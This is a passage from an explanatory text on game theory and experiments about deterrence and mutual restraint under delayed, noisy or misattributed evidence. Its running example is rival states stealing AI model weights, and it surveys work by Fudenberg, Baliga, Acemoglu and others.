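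In the simplest case, evidence never takes more than K rounds to arrive. The players divide the rounds into K + 1 separate games, called *threads*. If rounds are quarters and K is 3, there are four threads, one for each season, and what happens in spring affects only the players' choices in later springs. If B discovers a spring theft by early summer, it still waits until the next spring to respond. By then, both sides are certain to have all the evidence about the previous spring.

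Each thread is therefore an ordinary repeated game without lags, except that its rounds are K + 1 times as far apart, so its discount factor is δ^(K+1). If an outcome is possible without lags whenever δ is above some threshold, it is possible with lags whenever δ^(K+1) is above that threshold. With a threshold of 0.5 and K = 3, each player needs a quarterly δ above about 0.84.

This argument fails if evidence can take any length of time to arrive, or may never arrive. However many threads the players use, B might still be unaware of a theft when the thread's next round begins, and A can't tell whether it is. For two players, Fudenberg and colleagues solve this problem in three steps:

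1. They use enough threads that evidence nearly always arrives before the next round of its thread. Each thread then resembles a game in which late evidence is rare.
2. They divide play within each thread into long blocks. At the start of each block, a player's best strategy does not depend on what it believes the other has seen. Evidence about an earlier block that turns up late therefore gives nobody a reason to change course.
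3. They adjust the rewards and punishments between blocks to allow for the rare cases in which evidence was late or wrong.

The two players can then come as close to full restraint as they like. Fudenberg and colleagues do not know whether the result extends to more than two players.

The result also requires that evidence almost always be correct when it arrives, and that it rarely fail to arrive. A victim that misses 60% of thefts is far from meeting the second condition, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that patience and careful waiting will lead to restraint. Restraint may still be possible, because the theorem's conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary.

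Fudenberg and colleagues also consider noisy but public evidence, meaning that everyone who sees it sees the same thing, though perhaps at different times. Here the players need to talk, so in each round they announce what they have seen, and their messages arrive at once. If two reports contradict each other, the players abandon cooperation.

For this to work, a player who has seen nothing must believe that someone else probably has. Otherwise the player could invent a favourable report without fear of contradiction. Talk therefore works best when several parties can observe the same event. A theft recorded only in B's private logs does not meet this requirement, though it might if an outside security company or an ally could also see the evidence.

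All these results assume that δ is close enough to 1. For bounded lags, the required patience follows from the number of threads. For the other two cases, Fudenberg and colleagues prove that a high enough δ exists but do not calculate it. The results are therefore of limited use to a government that wants to know whether its rival is patient enough.

### Judging evidence in batches

Patient players can overcome delay, and when evidence is unreliable, delay can also help them. Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, compared lower interest rates, shorter rounds and faster reporting. These three changes have the same effect only when players observe one another perfectly. Otherwise, players can sometimes do better if reports arrive in batches.

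The payoffs in a later experiment from *Cooperative Institutions* (Evdokimov and Rahman, 2014) show why. Each of two players gets 15 points a round if both hold back and 2 if both violate. If only one violates, that player gets 20 and the other gets nothing. Neither sees the other's moves, but both see a public signal that is good three quarters of the time if both held back and half the time otherwise.

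Suppose the signal arrives every round. A player who violates gains 5 points and raises the chance of a bad signal from 1/4 to 1/2. To deter violations, the punishment after a bad signal must take away at least 20 points, so that the extra 1/4 chance of punishment cancels the gain. But players who hold back also see a bad signal a quarter of the time, so they lose at least 5 points a round to punishment on average. That leaves at most 10 points each, however patient they are.

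Now suppose that signals arrive in batches of T rounds (T is not a payoff here), and that punishment can follow only if every signal in the batch is bad. With five rounds in a batch, the chance that all are bad is 1 in 1,024 if both players hold back throughout. A single violation doubles it to 1 in 512. The extra risk from violating again equals the risk the players already face, so they again lose 5 points to punishment, but now once per batch instead of once per round. A second violation would double the risk again, so a threat that deters the first violation also deters the rest.

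| Rounds per batch | Average points for very patient players | Lowest δ at which the threat works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 12.5 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 14 | 0.998 |

The required patience rises quickly because punishment becomes so unlikely. Evdokimov and Rahman calculate that with batches of 20 rounds, a match would need an expected length of more than 1,000 years, even at the experiment's pace of 0.15 seconds per round. A more practical rule they describe allows punishment when more than half the signals in a large batch are bad. Only a quarter should be bad if both players hold back, so innocent players would seldom be punished.

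Obara and Bhaskar (2019), in *Reputation and Information Lag*, find a similar benefit from delay when a firm sells to a series of customers who learn about quality late. The firm's best possible payoff depends on how long it expects to wait for the first news about any of its products. Suppose honest trade earns the firm 1 point, and cutting corners earns it another half point but doubles the chance of a bad product from 1/4 to 1/2. A very patient firm can average at most 0.5 points if news is immediate and 0.75 if news always arrives one period late. If news is equally likely to arrive at once or two periods late, the maximum is 0.71, because some news comes early.

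Variable lags are thus a disadvantage here, whereas in the restraint condition a mixture of quick and slow discoveries deters more than a fixed lag with the same average. The results differ because the restraint condition measures only how strongly A fears retaliation, while Obara and Bhaskar also count what honest parties lose when bad luck triggers punishment. Their result does not directly apply to two states that can both retaliate for years, because each of their customers buys only once.

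A government with noisy alarms can reduce wrongful retaliation by reviewing the alarms in batches. Suppose that government B's security team raises a false alarm in 5% of peaceful months and detects 40% of thefts by its rival, A. If B answered every alarm, it would retaliate against an innocent A at least once in 46% of years. If B instead reviewed each year's alarms together and retaliated only after three or more, it would retaliate against an innocent A in 2% of years. It would still retaliate in 92% of years if A stole every month.

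But one theft in the year would raise the chance of retaliation only from 2% to 5%. To deter that theft, retaliation would have to make A lose about 33 times what it gained, compared with about three times if B responded to each alarm separately. A yearly review therefore works well against a long campaign but poorly against a single theft, which may be all A needs if it is stealing model weights.

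### Price wars that nobody caused

Firms in a price-fixing cartel also have to act on noisy evidence, since a low market price may reflect cheating or weak demand. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models firms that agree on a trigger price. If the market price falls below it, they all compete for a fixed period and then limit their output again.

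A firm that secretly produces more earns more now but makes a price war more likely. If the trigger price and the length of the punishment are right, the two effects balance and no firm cheats. Price wars still happen, because demand is sometimes low.

Every firm knows that nobody cheated, but they go through with the price war anyway, because each firm would start to overproduce if low prices had no consequences. No firm gains by staying out, since restricting output while the others compete would only lower its own profit.

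Green and Porter give an example in which the price has a 2.5% chance of falling below the trigger in any normal week and each price war lasts ten weeks. The cartel then has about one price war a year and spends a fifth of its time in one. These figures are close to estimates for an American railway cartel in the 1880s. This kind of enforcement can therefore be expensive even when everyone keeps the agreement.

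Two states could copy the fixed length of the punishment, which prevents an endless feud. The trigger would be harder to copy, because A does not see B's alarms and so can't tell a limited punishment from the end of the arrangement.

B could announce that it was retaliating and when it would stop, but A would have to believe the alarms were real. B's public might also struggle to understand why the government was punishing a rival that had probably done nothing wrong.

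### How people respond to delay

The theoretical case for waiting depends on players being patient and understanding the rule they follow. In experiments, people usually cooperate more when responses come quickly.

In *A Continuous Dilemma*, Friedman and Oprea (2009) paired students in 60-second prisoner's dilemma games. Some students could change their choice at any moment and immediately see their partner's. In the later games, the median pair in this group both cooperated 81% to 93% of the time, depending on the payoffs. The group's average over the whole experiment was about 71%, compared with 31% when the minute was divided into eight rounds and below 5% when there was only one decision.

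In further sessions, they divided the minute into 2 to 60 rounds. Cooperation fell almost in a straight line as the rounds became longer, from near the level of continuous play with one-second rounds to almost nothing with 30-second rounds. When players could respond quickly, the median player who broke off cooperation gained less than a cent before one of the two changed course, and a player who tried to restart it also risked less than a cent.

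Friedman and Oprea changed both how long a choice was fixed and how quickly players could respond. The players could see each other's choices without error, and Pearce and colleagues found that the two changes are equivalent in that setting. The experiment therefore supports the theory's claim that delay hurts when evidence is reliable, but it does not test the claim that delay helps when evidence is noisy.

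Locey and Rachlin (2012), in *Temporal Dynamics of Cooperation*, varied the delay more directly. People playing against a tit-for-tat computer program cooperated more when its reply came soon after their own choice. Locey and Rachlin suggest that in real conflicts, faster retaliation might encourage cooperation as effectively as harsher retaliation, with less harm.

The timing of forgiveness matters too. In *Reciprocity and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, Komorita, Hilty and Parks (1991) had students play against a program that responded either at once or one round late. The students were told that their opponent was another person. In both experiments, they cooperated less when the program was slow to return their cooperation.

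A state that detects violations slowly would struggle to avoid this kind of delay. If B usually takes a year to discover a theft, it also takes a year to become confident that A has stopped. A would receive nothing for its restraint during that year and might abandon it. B could return to restraint earlier, but would risk rewarding a rival that was still stealing.

People react differently to delay. Parks and Rumble, in *Elements of Reciprocity and Social Value Orientation*, found that players who cared about joint results cooperated most when the opponent returned their cooperation immediately. Players who cared only about their own results cooperated most when the opponent played ordinary tit-for-tat, and those who wanted to beat the other player cooperated most when retaliation was late. This gives a government another reason to find out what its rival wants before choosing a rule.

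Unlike these experiments, Evdokimov and Rahman's included the noisy signals that make delay useful in theory. They had 248 students play the game with the 15-point reward for mutual cooperation, most of them at 0.15 seconds a round. Some saw the signals as they happened, while others saw them only every 100 rounds, or 15 seconds. In theory, the delay should have raised the most a pair could earn from 20 points a round to more than 29.

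Delay made the players worse off, reducing cooperation by about 10 percentage points and average earnings by 1.25 points a round, compared with a baseline of about 56% cooperation and 9.9 points. Differences in the players' first choices explained most of the effect. Players who expected delayed information were less likely to start by cooperating, so many pairs never had a cooperative relationship for the batches to protect.

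Slowing the game to one second a round made no significant difference, which suggests that lack of time to think was not the main problem. A government would have far more time, and analysts who could work out a suitable threshold. But it would also have to trust its rival to follow the same complicated rule, and the experiment gives little reason to expect such trust to arise without help.

In some sessions, players could tell their partner how often they planned to cooperate and what signal would change their mind, which raised cooperation by about 11 percentage points. Under the standard theory, players who respond only to public signals can earn at most 10 points each. Players who could communicate earned significantly more than that when they saw the signal immediately, and about 10 points when they saw it late.

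The players in these sessions announced how they would respond to evidence, whereas players in the model of Fudenberg and colleagues report the evidence itself. An intelligence service would find it much easier to announce its response. B could tell A what would provoke retaliation and how long the retaliation would last without revealing how B detects thefts. But the more exactly B described the threshold, the more safely A could steal just below it.

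## Blaming the wrong party when there are several suspects

Even if A and B agree on exactly what will provoke retaliation, a third state can set them against each other. Suppose A, B and C each play tit-for-tat with the other two. In round 2, C copies B's weights with tools that B's investigators associate with A.

| Round | Theft | What the victim concludes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | C steals from B | A did it |
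| 3 | B steals from A | B attacked without cause |
| 4 | A steals from B | A has stolen again |
| 5 | B steals from A | B has attacked again |

A and B had both held back until then, but now they are caught in an ordinary echo, while C keeps the weights and faces no response. Contrite tit-for-tat doesn't help, because neither A nor B thinks it is in the wrong. Win-stay, lose-shift would end a single quarrel between them within three rounds, but C would count its theft as a success and keep stealing.

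In *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky describe a hypothetical feud that escalates after the United States blames the wrong country. Iranian operatives steal American fighter-jet plans through a server in China, using North Korean coding techniques. The United States blames China and paralyses Chinese military networks for a week. China sees the accusation as a pretext and attacks the power grid around Washington, and the American president responds with a missile strike.

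### How a third state raises both error rates

Let m be the share of detected thefts that B blames on the wrong state. B leaves a theft by A unanswered if it misses the theft or blames C for it. For A and B, the missed-detection rate therefore rises from β to β + (1 − β)m.

The false-alarm rate rises too, because B may blame A for something C did. Suppose that A and C never steal from B in the same round, and let q be the chance that C steals when A holds back. B then wrongly accuses A at a rate of roughly α + q(1 − β)m.

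The table starts from a false-alarm rate of 1% and a missed-detection rate of 30%, with b = 3, c = 1 and very patient states. It assumes that C steals from A as often as from B, however A and B respond.

| Wrong blame (m) | Thefts by C (q) | B wrongly accuses A | A's thefts go unanswered | Highest g that deters A | Restraint between A and B at g = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | any | 1% | 30% | 52% | 97% |
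| 20% | 0% | 1% | 44% | 39% | 98% |
| 20% | 10% | 2.4% | 44% | 38% | 95% |
| 20% | 50% | 8% | 44% | 31% | 85% |

A can't lower the 8% by behaving better, since it is already holding back. Making B's alarms less sensitive to harmless events wouldn't lower it either, because C's thefts are real. Catching more thefts would raise it. If B missed only 10% of thefts instead of 30%, C's thefts would lead to wrong accusations in 9% of rounds instead of 7%.

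B would do less damage by overlooking the thefts it now blames on the wrong state. A's thefts would still go unanswered 44% of the time, but wrong accusations would fall back to 1%, and restraint between A and B would rise from 85% to 98%.

### Why one aggressive attacker emboldens the others

In this arithmetic, B makes mistakes at a fixed rate. A real government would also consider which of its rivals had been most active lately, and its rivals would know that. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) studies what happens when one defender faces several possible attackers.

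At most one attacker gets an opportunity, and it decides whether to attack. The defender then receives a signal, which stands for all its evidence, such as the location of the servers and the style of the code. Unless the signal is that everything looks normal, the defender may retaliate against one or more of the suspects.

An attacker gains an amount that only it knows, and loses 1 if the defender retaliates against it. The defender suffers a large loss from an attack. It recovers a smaller amount, y, by retaliating against the culprit, but retaliating against an innocent state leaves it with y − 1, which is a loss. So it retaliates only against a suspect whose probability of guilt is above 1 − y, which is 75% when y = 1/4.

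An attacker weighs its gain against how much attacking raises its own risk of retaliation. The risk of being punished for other states' attacks does not deter it, because it faces that risk whether or not it attacks. The restraint condition subtracts α for the same reason.

Now suppose an intrusion leaves traces that fit A and C equally well, and there are no false alarms. If A and C attack equally often, each is guilty with probability 50%. If C triples its attacks, the probability that A is guilty falls to 25%. B becomes less willing to retaliate against A, so A attacks more often as well. In *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2025) attribute this to the defender's finite supply of suspicion, some of which an aggressive attacker uses up.

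This feedback does not escalate indefinitely, because suspicion of each attacker depends on how often it attacks relative to the others. If they all doubled their attacks, each would be at least as suspect as before. The model therefore has only one equilibrium. In some models of crime waves, by contrast, high crime overwhelms the police, so both a high and a low crime rate can persist.

B also needs to watch rivals other than its most aggressive one. If it blamed that rival for everything, a quieter state could attack without any risk. Baliga and colleagues use this point to criticize the American cyber strategy of 2018, which concentrated on China and Russia.

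An active third state, C, makes it harder for states A and B to maintain mutual restraint. If B is careless, it punishes A for C's thefts. Even if B is careful, C's activity makes it begin to doubt A's guilt when A really has stolen, which gives A more reason to steal.

### When better attribution helps and when it backfires

Reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence in the model, because each remaining alarm is more convincing. Better detection also helps if it leaves the suspects as easy to tell apart as before, or if the newly detected attacks are always traced to the right culprit.

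B also does better to miss an attack by C than to detect it and blame A. C goes unpunished either way, but wrongly blaming A makes B distrust evidence against A. Tit-for-tat players should likewise prefer a missed theft to a wrong accusation, in their case because the accusation starts a feud.

Detecting more attacks can backfire if the additional ones detected are hard to attribute. In an example from Baliga and colleagues, with the states renamed here, B retaliates only if it is at least 75% sure who attacked. The table gives the probability of each piece of evidence after an attack.

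| Attacker | B notices nothing | Clue 1 | Clue 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| C, before B improves its detection | 1/3 | 2/3 | none |
| C, afterwards | none | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Before the improvement, A takes 50% of its opportunities to attack and C takes 80%. If clue 1 appears, there is a 76% probability that C is guilty, while clue 2 can only come from A. B retaliates after either clue, which deters each attacker whenever it would gain little from attacking.

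B then learns to detect every attack by C, but the attacks it used to miss now produce clue 2. If A and C went on attacking at the same rates, clue 2 would point to A with a probability of only 38%, and to C with 62%. Neither probability is high enough for B to blame either of them, so B stops retaliating after clue 2. A then faces no retaliation and attacks at every opportunity. Because A is now more active, clue 1 points to C with a probability of only 62%, so B stops retaliating after clue 1 too, and C also attacks at every opportunity. B now retaliates against no attacks, even though it detects a larger share of them than before.

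Seeking too much certainty before retaliating can do harm even with a single suspect. In another example, an alarm goes off in three-quarters of the rounds when A attacks and in a quarter of the peaceful rounds. A's gain from attacking is 1/3, and B retaliates if it is at least 50% sure that A attacked. A attacks a quarter of the time. A can't always hold back in this model, because B would then dismiss every alarm as false and A could attack safely.

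Suppose B discovers a piece of code that only A uses, and finds it in a quarter of A's attacks. Whenever the code appears, B is certain that A attacked. But an alarm without the code is now weaker evidence against A, so B retaliates less often after such alarms, and A's rate of attack rises from a quarter to a third.

These perverse results depend on the attackers knowing how good B's attribution is. B could only gain by improving its attribution in secret. Baliga and colleagues expect the same effects when attackers have partial knowledge, and a government that advertises its skill to deter attacks would be giving attackers that knowledge.

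### Whom a thief imitates

C may also be able to choose whom B suspects. Baliga and colleagues add a state that can carry out false-flag operations by copying other states' methods. Other things being equal, it prefers to copy a state that attacks often and whose attacks are easy to detect, identify and imitate.

Suppose that in a typical year B finds 20 genuine intrusions with A's marks and two with those of a fourth state, D. If C adds two forgeries with A's marks, it is responsible for 2 of the 22, or 9%. If it copies D instead, it is responsible for 2 of the 4, or half. C is therefore much safer imitating A. Russian hackers might have wanted to route their attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics through North Korean addresses for the same reason.

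An active thief can also exploit this uncertainty by claiming that someone framed it. Baliga and colleagues suggest that fear of false flags helps explain why the United States has been reluctant to retaliate for intrusions traced to China. A good record does not remove the difficulty, because if B trusts A, it will be slower to believe any evidence against A, whether forged or genuine.

In the model, a state copies others only to avoid punishment, but a state might also do so to start a fight. In Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018), Baliga notes that anyone who wanted a war between the United States and China would have every reason to make a hack look Chinese. If C is behind in AI and would benefit from a feud between the two leaders, A and B, it gains from B's retaliation against A as well as from what it steals.

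### What a victim should commit to

So far the defender has decided how to respond only after seeing each signal. If it can commit to a response beforehand, for example through standing military orders, every attacker attacks less often. But the best commitment does not always involve retaliating more after every alarm.

In one example, B sometimes receives a weak alarm, which is equally likely whether or not A attacked, and sometimes a strong one, which is three times as likely after an attack. If B decides case by case, it retaliates after half of the alarms of each kind, and A attacks at every opportunity. A attacks so often that even a weak alarm is quite likely to coincide with a real attack. B does better if it commits to ignoring weak alarms and retaliating after three quarters of strong ones. A then holds back whenever its gain from attacking is small.

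This suggests an improvement on generous tit-for-tat, which forgives at random. Retaliating after a weak alarm raises A's risk of punishment by the same amount whether A stole or showed restraint, so B can forgive all weak alarms without losing any deterrence. B should forgive when the evidence is weakest and be strict otherwise. *A Potent-but-Patient Approach* gives governments much the same advice.

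Baliga and colleagues also advise B to direct its extra threats at the rivals it can most easily deter, who may not be the most aggressive. A rival is easier to deter if its attacks are easy to attribute or if it has a lot to lose from retaliation. Once such a rival attacks less, B is less likely to blame it for the others' attacks.

In the 2020 model, giving B a more destructive way to retaliate always strengthens deterrence, but adding a milder option can weaken it, because B will be tempted to use the milder option whenever it is unsure. This result applies poorly to two states that can both retaliate, since an innocent A would have more reason to hit back after a harsher punishment.

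### Whether to accuse anyone

A victim that knows who attacked it may still prefer to say nothing. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame*, a 2017 paper by Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, including Axelrod, models this choice as a "blame game". An attacker is vulnerable if blame would hurt it, perhaps because the victim can strike back or because exposure would be embarrassing. Blaming a vulnerable attacker benefits the victim. Blaming an invulnerable one makes the victim look weak, but staying silent also hurts the victim, especially if the public is angry.

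Suppose B gains 2 by blaming a vulnerable attacker, loses 4 by blaming an invulnerable one and loses 1 by staying silent. If B doesn't know which kind it faces, it should blame the attacker only if it thinks the chance that the attacker is vulnerable is above 50%. If public anger raises the loss from silence to 3, the threshold drops to 17%. A government under pressure at home may therefore make accusations that it would otherwise consider too risky.

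Peace is stable in this game only if both sides are vulnerable. Even then, a third party or an accident can end it if B is confident enough to blame A and A has enough reason to attack B. Edwards and colleagues find that a victim rarely benefits from improving its own attribution, since an attacker with nothing to fear will attack anyway. But they also find that a large gap in ability between two rivals is dangerous, because the weaker one expects to be a victim and may attack first. A could therefore benefit from helping B trace thefts correctly, even though B might one day trace a theft to A.

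B could avoid some of the difficulty by holding a government responsible for every attack launched from its territory. This makes sense if the government can control the attackers. Edwards and colleagues cite Israel's warning in 2008 that it would hold Hamas accountable for rockets that another group fired from Gaza. Holding the government responsible makes much less sense if C has only rented a server in A.

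B might instead try to deter all its rivals by advertising how hard it can hit back. In *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (2022), Welburn, Grana and Schwindt model a defender making such claims to a single attacker, who can't check them. A state can't easily prove that it has a cyber weapon, because demonstrating one lets the target repair the flaw it exploits. An earlier version of the paper, *Deterrence and Cheap Talk* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2019), shows that the defender never tells the whole truth in equilibrium, because if the attacker believed every claim, the defender would sometimes gain by misstating its strength.

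Partly truthful claims can still deter some attacks. Under other conditions, the defender does better by using its claims to attract more attacks. When attacks are more common, its retaliation is less likely to hit an innocent party, and it can draw the attacks to times when it is strong. This strategy doesn't help a state that wants mutual restraint, but it gives A a reason to be wary of what B announces.

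### Feuds whose origin nobody knows

A feud that began with a wrong accusation may last so long that neither side knows how it started. In *Cycles of Conflict*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2014) model two groups that take turns acting, with a new generation making each decision. Each generation sees only a signal of the other group's last action, and that signal sometimes makes a peaceful action look hostile. Each group also fears that the other may be the kind that always attacks.

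Suppose that a group initially puts the chance that it faces a constant attacker at 10%, that one peaceful action in 20 looks hostile, and that the group will try peace if its estimate is 20% or less. If it sees hostility after the first turn, it raises its estimate to 69% and responds with hostility, and the conflict continues. But hostility seen after ten turns raises the estimate to only 22%, because a misunderstanding has had ten chances to start the conflict. On the twelfth turn the estimate drops below 20%, and the group tries peace. If the other group is peaceful too, the conflict ends until the next misunderstanding.

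When misunderstandings are rarer, a group takes longer to conclude that one has probably occurred. If only one peaceful action in 100 looks hostile and the threshold stays at 20%, the groups wait until turn 59. As misunderstandings become very rare, conflicts start less often but last longer, and the share of time in conflict does not fall to zero. Two tit-for-tat players have the same problem. The remedy here is to reduce both the groups' initial fear of each other and the number of errors.

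A group that knew it had started the conflict would restore peace at once, since it would understand why the other was hostile. After a wrong accusation, neither A nor B can find that it started the conflict, because C did. They could still reason that the conflict probably began with a mistake, and in the model that is enough to end it.

Each group would rather be peaceful if it were sure the other would be. Acemoglu and Wolitzky note that if the groups were in a prisoner's dilemma instead, they would always fight, because each generation is too short-lived to care about later retaliation. Their account therefore fits states that steal mainly out of fear better than states that steal for profit.

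### One defender is not two rivals

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* models one defender deterring attackers, not mutual restraint over time. The attackers never have to defend themselves, and an innocent state does not hit back when it suffers retaliation. Retaliating against the wrong state therefore causes a fixed loss. Between two tit-for-tat players, the same mistake starts a feud, and the loss depends on how long the feud lasts.

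Baliga and colleagues suggest that if every state could attack every other, retaliation against the wrong party might spread from one state to the next. But misattribution could also stop it from spreading, because a state that can't tell who stole from it may not retaliate against anyone.

In the later chapter by Acemoglu and Wolitzky, one side repeatedly decides how much to demand, and the other sees the demand imperfectly. If both see the same signal and are patient, a tripwire can deter excessive demands. If only the responder sees the signal, it is tempted to let a bad one pass as bad luck, like the trader with the rotten mangoes, and the threat loses its force. An outside body that told A and B what each had seen could therefore help, even without the power to punish.

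### Is attribution now good enough?

Many people who work on cyber policy would say this exaggerates the problem. Baliga and colleagues report that Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan argued in 2015 that attribution is a matter of probability and depends partly on what states make of it. On this view, a government needs only enough confidence for the response it has in mind, not proof. Edwards and colleagues cite sources in or close to the American government who think it is excellent at tracing an intrusion to a place, even to a neighbourhood. The Stimson Center (2025) regards cyber deterrence as mainly a question of political resolve, not technology.

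The arithmetic partly supports this view. If C steals in half of all rounds, reducing the share of detected thefts that B blames on the wrong state from 20% to 5% raises restraint between A and B from 85% to 92%. Reducing it to 1% raises restraint to 96%, almost as high as with perfect attribution.

Finding the building an attack came from doesn't reveal who ordered it. Edwards and colleagues stress that the attackers may be working for themselves, or may have acted without permission even if they are in a military facility. Governments have an incentive to exaggerate their skill at attribution, because a reputation for it deters attacks, so their claims about that skill are weak evidence. Good average accuracy may also hide poor accuracy against forgeries, because an attacker who plants false evidence will choose the kind that investigators are most likely to believe.

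Accuracy also takes time, and delay weakens deterrence. Suppose rounds last a month, C steals from B in 10% of them, and the monthly δ is 0.95. B blames the wrong state for 20% of the thefts it detects if it responds the next month, but for only 5% if it investigates for another six months. Waiting cuts the wrong accusations that C causes from 1.4% of months to 0.35%. It also lowers the left side of the restraint condition from 0.51 to 0.45, which is still above the 0.33 needed to deter A when b = 3 and c = 1. But with a monthly δ of 0.9, waiting lowers it from 0.48 to 0.31, and A would do better to steal.

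## How people play when signals are noisy

People may not choose the rules that theory and simulations show could survive noise. In laboratory experiments with noisy signals, many players let a first violation pass and retaliate only if more follow. Few play strict tit-for-tat, and almost nobody plays win-stay, lose-shift.

### Letting the first violation pass

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 people at a Harvard laboratory play a series of repeated games, each with a new partner. After every round the game had a 7/8 chance of continuing, so games lasted about eight rounds on average. In most sessions the computer flipped one intended move in eight. Players learned when it had flipped their own move but not when it had flipped their partner's. Both players saw the moves actually played, so these were execution errors under public monitoring.

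A player who violated gained 2 points (c), and the partner lost 3, 4, 5 or 8 points (b), depending on the session, so b/c ranged from 1.5 to 4. At 1.5, the only equilibrium is for both players to violate in every round. The restraint condition also fails at that ratio. With δ at 7/8 and both error rates at 1/8, its left side is 0.656 even for strict tit-for-tat, just below the required 0.667. Equilibria with restraint exist at the higher ratios.

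The table covers each session's last four games, when players had some experience.

| b/c | Error rate | Restraint in all rounds | Held back after partner's first violation | Returned to restraint after punishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1/8 | 32% | 17% or 29% | 15% |
| 2 | 1/8 | 49% | 63% | 18% |
| 2.5 | 1/8 | 61% | 67% | 33% |
| 4 | 1/8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |
| 4 | 1/16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 4 | none | 78% | 42% | 19% |

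(The paper gives both figures for a first violation at the lowest ratio.)

When one move in eight went wrong, players held back in 49% to 61% of rounds where an equilibrium with restraint existed, and in 32% where none did. Noise also made them slower to punish. At the higher ratios, they overlooked a partner's first violation 63% to 77% of the time, compared with 13% to 42% in the sessions without errors and two earlier error-free experiments.

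Many players said afterwards that they had assumed the first violation was an error. Their leniency does not seem to have come from kindness, because the amount players gave to a stranger in a separate task did not predict how lenient they were.

*Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics* (Camerer, Dreber and colleagues, 2016) repeated 18 experiments, including this one, and found a significant effect in the original direction for 11. FORRT's online atlas of replications, in its entry for *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, lists this experiment's replication as a success. Dreber worked on both the original and the replication project, but the project published its plans in advance. It tested only the main finding of each paper, and its effects averaged 66% of the original size. The direction of the result is therefore more secure than the exact percentages.

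### Which rules players used and what they earned

Fudenberg and colleagues estimated which rules players were using by finding the mixture of 20 candidate rules that best explained their choices. At the three higher ratios, about 60% of players used rules that tolerate a single violation, and only 6% to 9% used tit-for-tat. When the error rate was 1/16, 24% used tit-for-two-tats and 42% used a version that retaliates only after three violations in a row.

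Fudenberg and colleagues found no sign of win-stay, lose-shift in their estimates at the 1/8 error rate, even at a ratio of 4, where the strategy is an equilibrium. They suspect that people find it strange to return to restraint just after both sides have violated it.

The next table shows how many points each rule could expect per game, given the mixture of rules that the other players were using.

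| Rule | b/c = 1.5 | b/c = 2 | b/c = 2.5 | b/c = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-two-tats | 1.5 | 8.7 | 14.7 | 29.7 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.4 | 8.7 | 14.6 | 29.0 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 0.7 | 6.3 | 12.1 | 25.4 |
| Always violate | 3.7 | 8.5 | 11.3 | 21.0 |

At each of the three higher ratios, the rule in use that earned the most was a lenient one, but it earned only slightly more than tit-for-tat. Constant violation reduced earnings much more when b was high. Even so, between 9% and 16% of players at those ratios violated in more than 85% of their rounds, which gave them little chance to discover that restraint earned more.

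Leniency also did well because few players tried to exploit it. At all three higher ratios, a player who violated in the first round and then followed tit-for-two-tats would have earned slightly more than with any rule the players used, but almost nobody did so, according to the estimates. An intelligence service that studied its rival's habits would be more likely than these players to notice the opportunity.

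Players knew when their own moves had gone wrong, so they could have used contrite tit-for-tat, which involves accepting punishment for one's own mistakes. Because the list of 20 rules did not include it, the estimates cannot show how many people would accept such punishment.

### When each player sees a different signal

In those games, both players saw the same moves. *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2015) compared this kind of shared information with private signals. The experiment had 206 players at New York University. Each game had a 90% chance of continuing after each round, and b was 3.8 times c. One group saw their partners' actual moves. The other two groups saw signals that were wrong 10% of the time. Under public monitoring, both players saw both signals, while under private monitoring, each player saw only the signal about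 the other's move.

| Last four games | Perfect | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint in the first round | 65% | 73% | 61% |
| Restraint in all rounds | 46% | 58% | 46% |
| Held back after own restraint and a bad signal | 41% | 55% | 47% |
| Held back after own violation and a good signal | 22% | 47% | 35% |

Players with private signals held back as often as players with perfect information, although in theory private signals should undermine restraint, as they did for the two fruit traders. They also matched their partner's choice in 66% of rounds, which is below the 71% to 72% in the other groups but well above the rate that independent choices would produce.

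Over all rounds, the difference between public and private signals was not statistically significant. *Private Monitoring Revisited*, a later experiment with several sets of payoffs, finds that public signals produce more cooperation than private ones only when the ratio of benefit to cost is low. The good result at a ratio of 3.8 therefore gives little reassurance about stolen weights, where b may barely exceed c.

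Under private monitoring, the second most common rule, after constant violation, was a running score, which Aoyagi and colleagues estimate that 20% of players used. The score starts at zero, rises by one after a good signal and falls by one after a bad signal, and stays between −2 and 2. The player holds back as long as the score is zero or higher. A partner with a score of 2 can therefore produce two bad signals in a row without being punished, but a bad signal in the first round leads to immediate retaliation. A government could keep a similar score for a rival, but the rival could build up a good record so that it could commit a theft without being punished.

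### Weaker evidence and weaker retaliation

When signals become less accurate, a player has to respond to them more strongly to deter violations. In the restraint condition, a fall in 1 − α − β requires a rise in 1 − g. *Accuracy and Retaliation in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring* (Kayaba, Matsushima and Toyama, 2019) tested whether people make this adjustment. In the experiment, 224 students in Tokyo played with private signals that were 90% accurate for half of them and 70% accurate for the other half. Each game had a 29/30 chance of continuing after every round, and b was 5.5 times c.

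| | 90% accurate | 70% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint in all rounds | 85% | 60% |
| Restraint after a good signal | 92% | 73% |
| Restraint after a bad signal | 56% | 44% |
| Difference between the two | 36 points | 29 points |
| Difference required in equilibrium | 24 points | 47 points |

The difference between players' responses to good and bad signals measures how strongly they retaliate, and corresponds to 1 − g. With accurate signals, players retaliated somewhat more strongly than the equilibrium required. With less accurate signals, the equilibrium requirement was twice as high, but players retaliated slightly less than those with accurate signals did.

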